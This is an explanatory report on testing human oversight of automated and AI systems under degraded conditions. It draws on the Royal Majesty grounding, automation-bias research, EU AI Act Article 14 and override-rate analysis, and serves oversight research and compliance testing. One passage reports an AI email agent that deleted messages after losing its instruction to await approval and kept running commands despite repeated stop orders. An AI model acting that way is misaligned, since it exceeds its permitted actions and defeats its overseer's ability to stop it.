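# Testing whether human oversight of automated systems works under degraded conditions

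## What human oversight consists of and how it fails

Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system in use and can correct, override or stop it. This person, the overseer, might be a ship's officer watching an autopilot or a radiologist reviewing the findings of a diagnostic tool. Organisations often justify automating risky work by pointing to the overseer, and some laws require one, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The overseer matters most when the system goes wrong, but may then have misleading information or a stop command that does nothing. A test of oversight has to find out how people perform in those conditions.

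### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at midday on June 9, 1995, under an autopilot that followed a programmed track using position data from a GPS receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), gives the sequence of events. About an hour out of port, the receiver lost its satellite data because an antenna cable had come apart. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading and does not correct for wind or current. The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps and two small codes on its screen. It was in the chart room behind the bridge console, where the officers probably could not hear the chirps, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the manufacturer.

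The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a chart, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. An alarm would have sounded if the receiver's position had differed from the autopilot's own estimate by more than 200 metres, but both figures now came from the same speed and compass inputs, so they never diverged. A separate radio navigation receiver showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned during the voyage.

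On the second evening the chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and took it for that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that are not normally visible from the lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. At about 22:20 the ship veered without warning and he switched to manual steering. Five minutes later the ship ran onto a shoal about 17 miles from where the officers believed they were. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million.

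An officer could have overridden the autopilot at any point in those 33 hours. An override is the overseer's rejection or replacement of a system's output or action. Many systems also have a stop control, which is a button, command or procedure meant to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The *Royal Majesty* was sailing in a degraded condition, a state in which the AI or other automation, the information on display, the overseer or the control path works worse than the design assumes. A system reports an announced failure to the overseer, whereas a silent failure triggers no alert and the overseer must notice it unaided. The receiver did announce its failure, but in practice the officers had to notice it unaided, as they would a silent one. The chirps lasted one second in a room where the officers probably could not hear them. The two codes stayed on the receiver's screen for the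 rest of the voyage, but every watch officer later testified that he had not seen them.

### Approving decisions and intervening by exception

The phrase "human oversight" covers two different arrangements. In the first, a person must approve each of the system's proposed decisions before it takes effect, as when a radiologist reads an AI-generated report and signs or corrects it. In the second, the system acts on its own while a person watches and steps in only if something looks wrong. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* worked in the second way.

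Work stops when an approver is absent, but it continues when a monitor is absent, and her absence makes no difference until something fails. An approver can usually take longer over a doubtful case, while a monitor has only the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Approval also leaves a record of each decision, but when a monitor doesn't intervene, readers of the log can't tell whether she checked and was satisfied or was looking at something else.

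Oversight can change from approving actions in advance to monitoring by exception without anyone choosing the change. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent with access to her email, to suggest messages for deletion and to take no action until she told it to. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step in which agent software condenses a long conversation to make room for more, and the instruction to wait for her approval was lost. This left Yue monitoring by exception, from her phone, while the agent ran deletion commands. She asked what it was doing and, over the next three minutes, sent three messages ordering it to stop, but more commands kept appearing. She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records the deletions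 only as attempted, and the story rests on Yue's own posts.

### Five links in a chain

Yue noticed the failure within minutes and knew what she wanted, but her command had no effect. The ship's officers had working controls but did not notice that anything was wrong. To intervene successfully, an overseer has to detect the problem, diagnose it well enough to know which response fits, decide to intervene, and act while there is still time. The command then has to take effect. If any of these steps fails, the harm happens just as it would without an overseer.

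The chance of averting the harm is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm averted) = P(detect) × P(diagnose, given detection) × P(decide, given diagnosis) × P(act in time, given the decision) × P(command takes effect, given timely action)

A hypothetical overseer has success rates of 80, 90, 90, 80 and 95% at the five links. Of 1,000 failures, she detects 800 and correctly diagnoses 720. She decides to intervene in 648 and acts in time in about 518, and the command takes effect in about 492. The five rates average 87%, yet she averts the harm in only about 49% of failures. Perfect detection would raise that to about 62%, while a perfect stop control would raise it to only about 52%.

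Each rate has to come from cases that passed the earlier links, because trouble at one link affects the next. Someone who spots a fault late, for example, has less time to act on it. A drill in which an instructor calls out "stop now" will overstate how often an overseer presses the button after having to notice the fault unaided. The chain also covers only real failures. An overseer who halted the system at every slight irregularity would catch every real failure, so needless interventions need a separate count.

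### Why people who only monitor miss failures

The classic account of why these links weaken is psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The main ones are watching for failures and taking over when they happen, and automation makes people worse at both.

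Watching fails because human attention is limited. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Designers respond by adding an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either because, as she noted, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Twelve years later, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* copied coordinates every hour from a screen that also showed the failure codes, and they missed the codes.

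The operator cannot verify the computer's decisions in real time, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. He can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for making them, he has no sound basis for judging them. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control.

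Her paper relies largely on industrial experience. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, so it does not transfer directly to a reviewer with a steady flow of cases. Later psychologists named more specific mechanisms, which are easy to confuse.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself. People use the output as a shortcut because it is available, usually right, and saves them the effort of gathering evidence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a related effect in which people anchor on a system's output and then attend selectively to whatever agrees with it. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to find high risk in the file. On the *Royal Majesty*, the anchor was a radar map that showed the ship on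 its track, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

*Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has been reliable so far. It concerns where people look, unlike automation bias, which concerns what they do with an output in front of them. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Sterz and colleagues point out that moving attention away from a system that rarely fails is a reasonable choice. But each lapse without consequences reinforces the habit, a process known as learned carelessness.

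In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure after a run of correct performance and distinguished automation bias, which incorrect advice triggers, from complacency, which missing advice exposes. An overseer might cope with one kind of failure and not the other, so a test that contains only wrong outputs doesn't show what happens when the system fails to flag something.

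*Out-of-the-loop performance* is the slower and poorer performance of a person who has only been monitoring a system and must suddenly take control. Such a person has lost situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what the system is doing and what will happen next. Bainbridge explained the mechanism using working storage, which is what an operator controlling a plant by hand keeps in his head. It includes the results of his recent predictions and decisions as well as raw readings. Building up this picture takes time, and she noted manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do it. A monitor who has to act at once has no such picture and must decide on minimal information. Manual skill also fades with disuse. When the *Royal Majesty* veered, the second officer took the wheel without knowing why the ship had moved. The captain had to switch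 on a second radar and go to the chart room before he could order hard right rudder, and the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and ask what a person needs to achieve it. They give four conditions and call an overseer effective if and only if he or she meets all of them.

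*Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applicants, being able to disregard its recommendation may be enough. A stop button that does not work gives only a "pseudo-option", as did Yue's stop messages. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and see which action would reduce it. *Self-control* is the capacity to choose a course of action and follow through, which includes staying attentive. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can dull work. If supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles would make a normal person's mind wander, the condition fails however conscientious the overseer is. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Malice is the extreme failure, but a more ordinary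 one is an employee letting a doubtful output pass because each override requires a written report.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the first three conditions together. On their account, an overseer who lacks knowledge or power is not responsible for the harm that follows, regardless of the job description. They deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because a hospital and a factory need different amounts of each condition, so whoever tests a particular system has to decide how much is enough.

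*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops these conditions into a more practical framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar. It separates the *task layer*, where the AI and its users do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. The same person may have a role in both. Oversight happens at several levels. In real time, a radiologist corrects one patient's report. At the systemic level, a developer watches for declining accuracy over many cases. At the compliance level, an officer enforces legal or contractual duties. At each level, people repeatedly monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The framework also lists three preconditions for effective monitoring and two for effective intervention, which correspond roughly to the five links and the four conditions as follows.

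| Link | Example of its failure | Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Precondition in Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Officers overlook the receiver's failure codes | Epistemic access, self-control | Information is available; overseer can pick it out |
| Diagnosing | Chief officer mistakes one buoy for another | Epistemic access | Overseer interprets information correctly |
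| Deciding | Second officer hears the lookouts and does nothing | Fitting intentions, self-control | Overseer has authority and willingness |
| Acting in time | Captain's rudder order comes too late | Causal power, self-control | Overseer has the skill; intervention is feasible in the time left |
| Command taking effect | Yue's messages do not halt the agent | Causal power | Intervention is available and addresses the risk |

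Gaube and colleagues also separate three meanings of "effective" that are blurred in vague promises of oversight. *Handover* requires only that a person can take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. *Error detection* requires the person to find faulty outputs and decide whether to override them. *Synergy*, the most demanding, requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that the pair outperforms either alone. Evidence for handover is therefore not evidence for synergy. The group tried its planning template on four cases, including hiring, where it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Such documentation exercises can reveal that nobody has the job of stopping a system, but not how often someone with that job would succeed. The group warns that without that evidence, an organisation may have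 only an illusion of control and a convenient person to blame.

### Why normal operation is weak evidence

When a company runs a system for years without an accident, that record is mostly evidence that the system works, though the company may conclude that its overseers do their job. While outputs are correct, a reviewer who checks each one carefully and a reviewer who approves them all unread produce identical results. If a tool errs in one case out of 100, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches none of the errors.

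A long record of reliability also makes overseers less likely to detect a failure, even as it reassures management. The NTSB thought the ship's officers may have stopped comparing two independent position sources because GPS had served them well for three and a half years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Oversight that has worked before can also fail when the conditions it depended on change. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* had sounded during earlier GPS trouble, so the officers trusted it. It could not sound this time because the failure had made its two inputs identical. Yue's arrangement had worked well on what she called her "toy inbox", which was too small to trigger the compaction that later erased her instruction.

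Testing in calm conditions can still expose a bad safeguard. A stop button that does nothing on an ordinary day will not work in an emergency, and a rested reviewer who misses obvious errors is unlikely to do better when tired. Good results carry over much less reliably. Suppose the hypothetical overseer's five rates were all measured in calm conditions. If a misleading display halves her detection rate to 40% and a faster-moving fault cuts her rate of timely action from 80% to 50%, her overall success rate falls from about 49% to about 15%, even though the other three rates are unchanged.

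## Turning a written oversight requirement into a testable claim

Written promises of oversight usually leave out the conditions in which the overseer has to succeed. An ambulance service might write, "A trained dispatcher supervises the system at all times and can intervene when necessary." This sentence would be hard to prove wrong because it specifies no failure, deadline or success rate. A tester first has to turn it into a claim that a bad result would refute, and has to do the same with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

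### What Article 14 requires, and from when

*Article 14*, as currently worded on the European Commission's page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable overseers to do. The first includes detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", so the duty covers malfunctioning systems. But the article sets no success rate, time limit or workload limit for overseers.

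The Act's testing rules, set out on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, require numbers. High-risk systems must be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before they go on the market, and the tests must ensure compliance with the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and no inspector can tell from a design whether a tired dispatcher will notice a wrong output. That counts against the argument, which a developer could make, that Article 14 is a design rule that can be checked from the design alone and that the thresholds concern the software's accuracy.

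These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. For AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

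### Five duties, five claims

The five duties are easy to turn into a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives three sample items taken almost directly from the Act: the overseer has learned about the tendency to overtrust AI, she has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. An auditor could tick all three after reading a training record and looking at a screen.

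Suppose the ambulance service's software ranks emergency calls by urgency and sends ambulances by itself. A dispatcher watches and can change a ranking or halt automatic dispatch. For each duty, the table pairs a checklist item with a claim that a test could refute. The numbers are illustrative.

| Duty in Article 14(4) | Checklist item | Claim that a test could refute |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | Dispatchers have completed a course | When the software ranks a stroke as non-urgent and raises no alert, a trained dispatcher handling 20 calls an hour flags the error within two minutes in at least 90% of cases |
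| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Dispatchers have received a warning about over-reliance | When the software ranks a call wrongly on a busy shift, dispatchers who see its ranking choose the right one within a minute in at least 85% of cases, and at most 5 percentage points less often than dispatchers working without it |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The manual explains the urgency score | When a score is low only because information is missing, a dispatcher in the last hour of a night shift recognises this within 30 seconds in at least 95% of cases |
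| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output | The screen has an override function | With 15 calls waiting, a dispatcher who has flagged a wrong ranking corrects it within 30 seconds in at least 95% of cases, even though each correction requires a written reason |
| (e) Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | There is a stop button | When the software is sending ambulances to wrong addresses over a slow network, a lone dispatcher's stop command ends automatic dispatch within 10 seconds and moves every waiting call to a manual queue, in at least 99% of attempts |

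The claim for duty (a) specifies a silent failure. Dispatchers would probably do better if the software announced the problem, so a good result with alerts would not support the claim. The test for duty (b) uses an unassisted baseline, meaning how well the same people do the same task without the AI. Some calls are hard for anyone to rank, and without the baseline a tester might blame automation bias for mistakes that dispatchers would have made anyway.

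Duty (c) is about what a score means. A dispatcher can recite the manual's definition and still be reassured by a low score when the software had little information. The claim for duty (d) starts after the dispatcher has flagged the error, so it covers only whether she is willing and able to act on what she knows, despite the paperwork.

For duty (e), somebody first has to define the safe state. Rules for algorithmic trading define it for "kill functions", which must cancel a firm's outstanding orders. A safe state is harder to define for a driverless car in moving traffic. A working group at a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany asked whether such a car has a safe state at all and whether an overseer could always force it into one. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt et al., 2025) reports that another group had trouble defining a safe state for job-matching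 software, which doesn't operate in real time. Halting the ambulance software is safe only if somebody can then take over the waiting calls by hand.

Dispatchers could meet each of these standards and still fail too often, because success rates multiply across the steps from detection to effect. The main claim should therefore cover the whole path from the fault to the outcome. Testing the narrower claims helps identify which step failed.

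### Checklists against experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum expect compliance testing to range from checklists to experiments. Checklists are cheap and familiar to auditors. But an organisation may tick every item without its overseers being effective, and the list can grow without end, since an auditor could also ask about each overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the right outputs. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining the AI's outputs, to see which helps overseers most.

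This position paper reports no trial of either method, so it does not show how often ineffective oversight passes a checklist. It does describe the difficulties of running experiments. They need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. Some requirements have no ground truth, meaning no agreed right answer to mark the overseer against. Results may not carry over between settings, since watching autonomous vehicles requires long periods of vigilance, while overseeing a hiring tool may require training in ethical reasoning. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one.

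Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods. For example, an organisation could start with a checklist and add an experiment if the checklist's results were not clear enough. They list finding a workable combination among the challenges for the near future.

The combination would reduce the cost, because many systems would never reach an experiment. But only an unclear answer would lead to an experiment, and a clear answer can still be misleading. The answer to "Is there a stop button?" is yes whether or not the button works on a slow network. Similarly, an auditor could have confirmed that the *Royal Majesty* had a position alarm and that its officers plotted the ship's position every hour.

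A "no" can settle the matter without an experiment, since a system with no means of stopping it fails duty (e), but a "yes" only establishes that there is something to test. The "yes" cases should then be tested in order of severity, starting with failures that could kill someone before anybody else could step in. Nuclear regulators already expect operating crews to validate a new control room in a simulator, so the expense is conceivable where the stakes are high.

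A checklist can't provide a correct answer where none has been agreed. Suppose a hiring tool's developer counts a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This breaks the developer's rule, but an overseer might still judge the process fair, and EU courts have relied more on context than on statistics to decide what counts as discrimination. A tester therefore can't mark the overseer's verdict right or wrong. She can test something narrower, such as whether the overseer notices within a day that the ratio has fallen below 80% and refers the case to someone with authority to decide it. Many other failures do have an agreed answer, such as when software ranks a stroke as non-urgent.

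The combination does not deal with context or retesting either, but a well-written claim can help with both. If it states the workload and staff it covers, readers can see where it does not apply. It can also state which changes would invalidate it. If the stop command moved to a new network, for example, testers would have to repeat the test for duty (e) but could keep the result for duty (c).

The Dagstuhl seminar that Langer co-organised led to the framework by Gaube and colleagues. Its participants proposed measuring the overseer's knowledge and mental workload, the AI's performance with and without oversight, the time taken to resolve a problem, and whether the overseer followed the protocol. They also planned a software toolkit to make oversight testable. The seminar's legal group noted that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight involves a value judgement. An experiment can estimate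 what share of wrong rankings dispatchers correct, but somebody has to decide whether 85% is enough and answer for that decision.

### What a duty of awareness can require

Duty (b) is unusual because it requires awareness, which is a state of mind. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that developers will treat it as only a duty to tell overseers that the bias exists.

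They reject that reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which they think would mean nothing if nobody checked whether the warnings worked. If awareness alone is not enough, they argue, the law requires proportionate measures shown to reduce the bias. The wording only partly supports them, since it requires overseers to "remain aware" and does not mention reducing anything. Awareness also does not always determine behaviour. A dispatcher may be able to explain automation bias perfectly and still accept a wrong ranking at four in the morning, while a lighter workload might improve her decisions without making her more aware. A tester therefore has to know which reading of the law she is testing, because a quiz would measure awareness and a comparison with the unassisted baseline would measure behaviour.

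Proving a breach afterwards would be hard, because establishing bias usually takes many data points and re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. A test before the system goes into use would provide data that is difficult to reconstruct later. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost. More modestly, they propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research, so that the duty changes as the evidence does.

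They also warn that a developer who fears liability for automation bias could fill the screen with doubts about the software's reliability, which might lead overseers to reject correct outputs. Any claim about duty (b) should therefore also limit the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags.

### What the provider and the deployer must each supply

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, limitations, oversight measures and logging, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 13* page.

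According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 places the duty of awareness of automation bias on the provider, but the deployer controls workload and working conditions, which also cause the bias. They argue that courts should read the two articles together and hold deployers responsible for the causes they control.

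A testable claim needs information from both the software's provider and the ambulance service that uses it. The provider knows which calls the software tends to misjudge, when it raises an alert and how quickly a stop command takes effect. The ambulance service knows who works at night, how many calls they handle and how soon a delay harms patients. Because the provider has to test before selling, it must use stand-in dispatchers and an assumed workload. If it tested at 20 calls an hour and says so in the instructions, a service whose dispatchers handle 40 can see that the result does not cover them.

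The provider has a duty to test but doesn't have the real working conditions, so the service would then need to repeat the test in its own control room. However, Article 26, as it stood in May 2026, did not explicitly require the service, as the deployer, to test its overseers.

### What the draft standards add

Technical standards could close this gap. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. No such standard exists yet for Article 14. European standards bodies originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in a draft called prEN 18229-1. They have since split it, and CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) now covers only logging. Older guidance can mislead readers by referring them to the combined draft, as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA,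 Spain's AI supervisory agency, still does.

Human oversight is now in Part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and set 7 October as the deadline for comments (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The contents list includes clauses on "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict", "Testing for automation bias" and "Safe state transition". These are the right subjects for a test of degraded conditions, and the draft evidently covers some kind of testing. However, it is unclear from the headings whether a provider must show that overseers reach a given success rate or only document that it ran a test. The text may also change after the consultation.

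The international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, is less likely to require evidence of performance. DIN's *Information technology* project page lists a November 2025 draft titled "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems", and ISO guidance documents contain recommendations, not requirements. A customer could still write the draft's recommendations into a contract. For now, an organisation that wants evidence of performance has to set its own standard.

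### One statement rewritten

A testable version of an oversight requirement could read: "Under [condition], [overseers] will [detect, correct or stop] [failure] within [time limit] in at least [rate] of cases, and will intervene in no more than [rate] of cases where the system is right. This claim lapses if [change]."

The ambulance service's original statement was:

> A trained dispatcher supervises the system at all times and can intervene when necessary.

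The rewritten version is:

> This claim covers dispatchers who have completed the provider's course, have used the software for at least three months, and are working alone in the last four hours of a night shift, handling 20 calls an hour. In at least 85% of the life-threatening calls that the software ranks as non-urgent without raising an alert, they will notice the error, correct the ranking and have an ambulance assigned within three minutes of the call appearing on screen. They will wrongly raise the priority of no more than 5% of the calls the software ranks correctly. The claim lapses if the provider updates the ranking model or the screen layout, if the workload rises above 20 calls an hour, or after 12 months.

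If dispatchers corrected only 70 of 100 such calls in a trial under these conditions, the service would have to drop the claim. It could then reduce the workload, ask the provider to change the software, or stop relying on dispatchers to catch this failure.

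## Checking operating records and incidents before running a test

If the ambulance service has already used the software for a year, it has a log of every ranking, every correction by a dispatcher and the time of each. Examining this log takes far less work than running a trial. The log is sometimes enough to refute the service's claim, but it can rarely confirm it, because people mark only the errors they notice.

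### What to look for in a log

A useful log records what the software produced, when the output appeared on the screen, what the overseer did and when, and what eventually happened. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists seven conditions for effective human review of AI systems that write, defend and test software, and gives indicators for each. Some indicators require an exercise, such as timing how long it takes to halt the system. Others, including review time, queue length and the override rate, come from ordinary records. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how well these indicators predict what reviewers catch. The table adapts three of them to the ambulance service and adds escalations and detection lag.

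| Indicator | Compare it with | What a bad figure may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The software's measured error rate | Errors are getting through | Dispatchers fix some errors by phone or radio, outside the log |
| Review time | The time a competent person needs for the same check | Dispatchers accept rankings unread | Many calls are easy |
| Queue length | The number of checks the staff can complete in an hour | Dispatchers rush or skip checks | One large accident caused a brief peak |
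| Escalations to a supervisor | The number of doubtful cases | Dispatchers don't know whom to ask, or have stopped asking | Dispatchers resolve doubtful cases themselves |
| Lag from failure to detection to action | The time before a patient comes to harm | Dispatchers notice too late, or notice in time but cannot act | Nobody knows exactly when the failure began |

Review time is the easiest of these to use, because it doesn't require anyone to decide who was right. Suppose a proper check of one ranking takes two minutes. At 20 calls an hour, a dispatcher needs 40 minutes for checking. At 40 calls she would need 80 minutes, so she cannot check every ranking. Because she monitors by exception, the software keeps sending ambulances anyway, and the only sign of the shortfall is the unchecked calls. If she had to approve each ranking before an ambulance left, the shortfall would produce a growing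 queue.

When there is too little time for a competent check, Ghanem recommends that organisations stop asking for approval of each action and instead set limits within which the system may act alone, then audit a sample of its actions. The limits should cover only actions that the organisation can undo quickly enough. This makes the advice hard to apply to ambulances, because recalling one from the wrong address doesn't recover the time the patient has lost.

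The median review time can be two minutes even if dispatchers accept a third of the rankings within five seconds, so a tester should look at the whole spread of times and separate night shifts and busy hours from the rest. A long review time is weak evidence that anyone read the call, because the log records only how long it was on the screen.

### Why an override rate alone proves nothing

Suppose the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a call is urgent, and gets 100 of them wrong. Its overseers override 100 decisions. The override rate matches the error rate exactly, which looks like good oversight, but any of these three overseers could have produced it:

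| Overseer | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Overrides only correct outputs | 0 | 100 | 200 |

The random overseer leaves 90 errors in place and creates 90 new ones, so the service would do better without him. The override rate can't distinguish between the three because it mixes two quantities:

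override rate = (error rate × detection rate) + (share of correct outputs × false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of errors that the overseer flags. The service can't calculate it from the override rate and the error rate alone, because they give one equation with two unknowns, the detection rate and the share of correct outputs that the overseer overrides.

However, the software's error rate and the dispatchers' override rate do limit the share of errors that dispatchers could have corrected. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and dispatchers override it in 4%, they cannot have corrected more than 40% of its errors. A service that claimed its dispatchers corrected 85% would have to withdraw the claim even before running a trial.

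To calculate the ceiling, the service has to measure the software's error rate independently. Qualified people could re-rank a random sample of past calls. They have to do this without seeing the software's ranking because, as Ghanem argues, a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. Auditing with a second AI model carries a similar risk, since models trained on overlapping data tend to make the same mistakes. The sample has to be random because complaints and past overrides include only errors that somebody already suspected.

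Ghanem also proposes the rule of thumb that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its outputs. This is too strong for short records. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, there is about a 60% chance that 50 outputs contain no errors. It is not plausible that 1,000 outputs contain none, but the operator may still have checked every case and lacked the information to spot the errors.

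### Policies that assume the overseer works

Many governments require human oversight of their algorithms without asking for any such evidence. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world and sorts them by what they require. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

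An agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an official click to accept each output. Officials who have discretion can override the algorithm, but they don't necessarily do so in the right cases. The documents that call for "meaningful" involvement suggest that the official should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information, but none of them includes a standard for judging whether this happens. Green concludes that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms.

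The review's field evidence includes opposite kinds of failure. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green regards the judges' overrides as mostly harmful, although counting overrides alone would make the judges look like better overseers than the police.

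Green found the documents through searches, and ten of them concern controversial US risk assessment tools, so the 20–14–7 split does not represent the world's laws. Judges also do not always depart from algorithms in the same direction. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial of a bail risk tool in which judges also disagreed with the tool in many cases, but its recommendations tended to be harsher than their decisions.

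In the same trial, judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation often made decisions that matched it, so agreement does not prove that a judge deferred to the tool. To measure the tool's influence, a tester has to compare the agreement rate among people who saw its output with the rate among people who didn't.

### When officials rarely disagree

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff interview inmates and enter their findings, and the software rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 "validators" then decide whether that rating is right. RisCanvi informs decisions on parole and temporary release, though officials can depart from it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a senior official said the validators' result matched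 the algorithm's in 95% of cases, "if not more". In Poland, job centre staff who used software to sort unemployed people into categories of support also rarely departed from its results.

Officials may seldom disagree with the system because it is usually right. Good overseers of software that errs in 1% of cases would override about 1% of its outputs. Whether this explains the low override rate for RisCanvi depends on how often the tool errs, and AlgorithmWatch reported that it had no external audit in its first 11 years, which is most of its history.

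*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) has since compared RisCanvi's predictions with what happened to 1,881 people released in 2019. The predictions were correct for 71.5% of them. Only 29% returned to prison for a new offence within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been correct for 71%. RisCanvi missed 84% of those who returned.

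These results weaken the officials' reply, but they don't show that the validators should have overridden 28.5% of assessments. The 95% figure is one official's estimate and covers three risk levels and inmates at every stage of their sentence, whereas the accuracy figure is for a yes-or-no prediction about people leaving prison. The validators also could not have known what would happen over the next five years, so when someone rated low-risk reoffends, it doesn't follow that a careful assessor would have given a higher rating. A fairer test would compare the validators' decisions with those of independent assessors who read the same files without seeing the score.

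Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative models from the same kind of prison data, and for an average person, any two of them gave the same prediction 91% of the time. Yet combining the models by taking the lowest predicted risk for each person still gave the wrong result for more than a quarter of people. The models agreed because they largely made the same mistakes. A validator who relies on the same file as the algorithm may also repeat its mistakes.

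*El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal paper, goes further. It cites RisCanvi and VioGén, a police tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, and concludes that the oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. But the Act's oversight duties for such systems do not apply until December 2027, so the record of these tools can only show how earlier arrangements worked.

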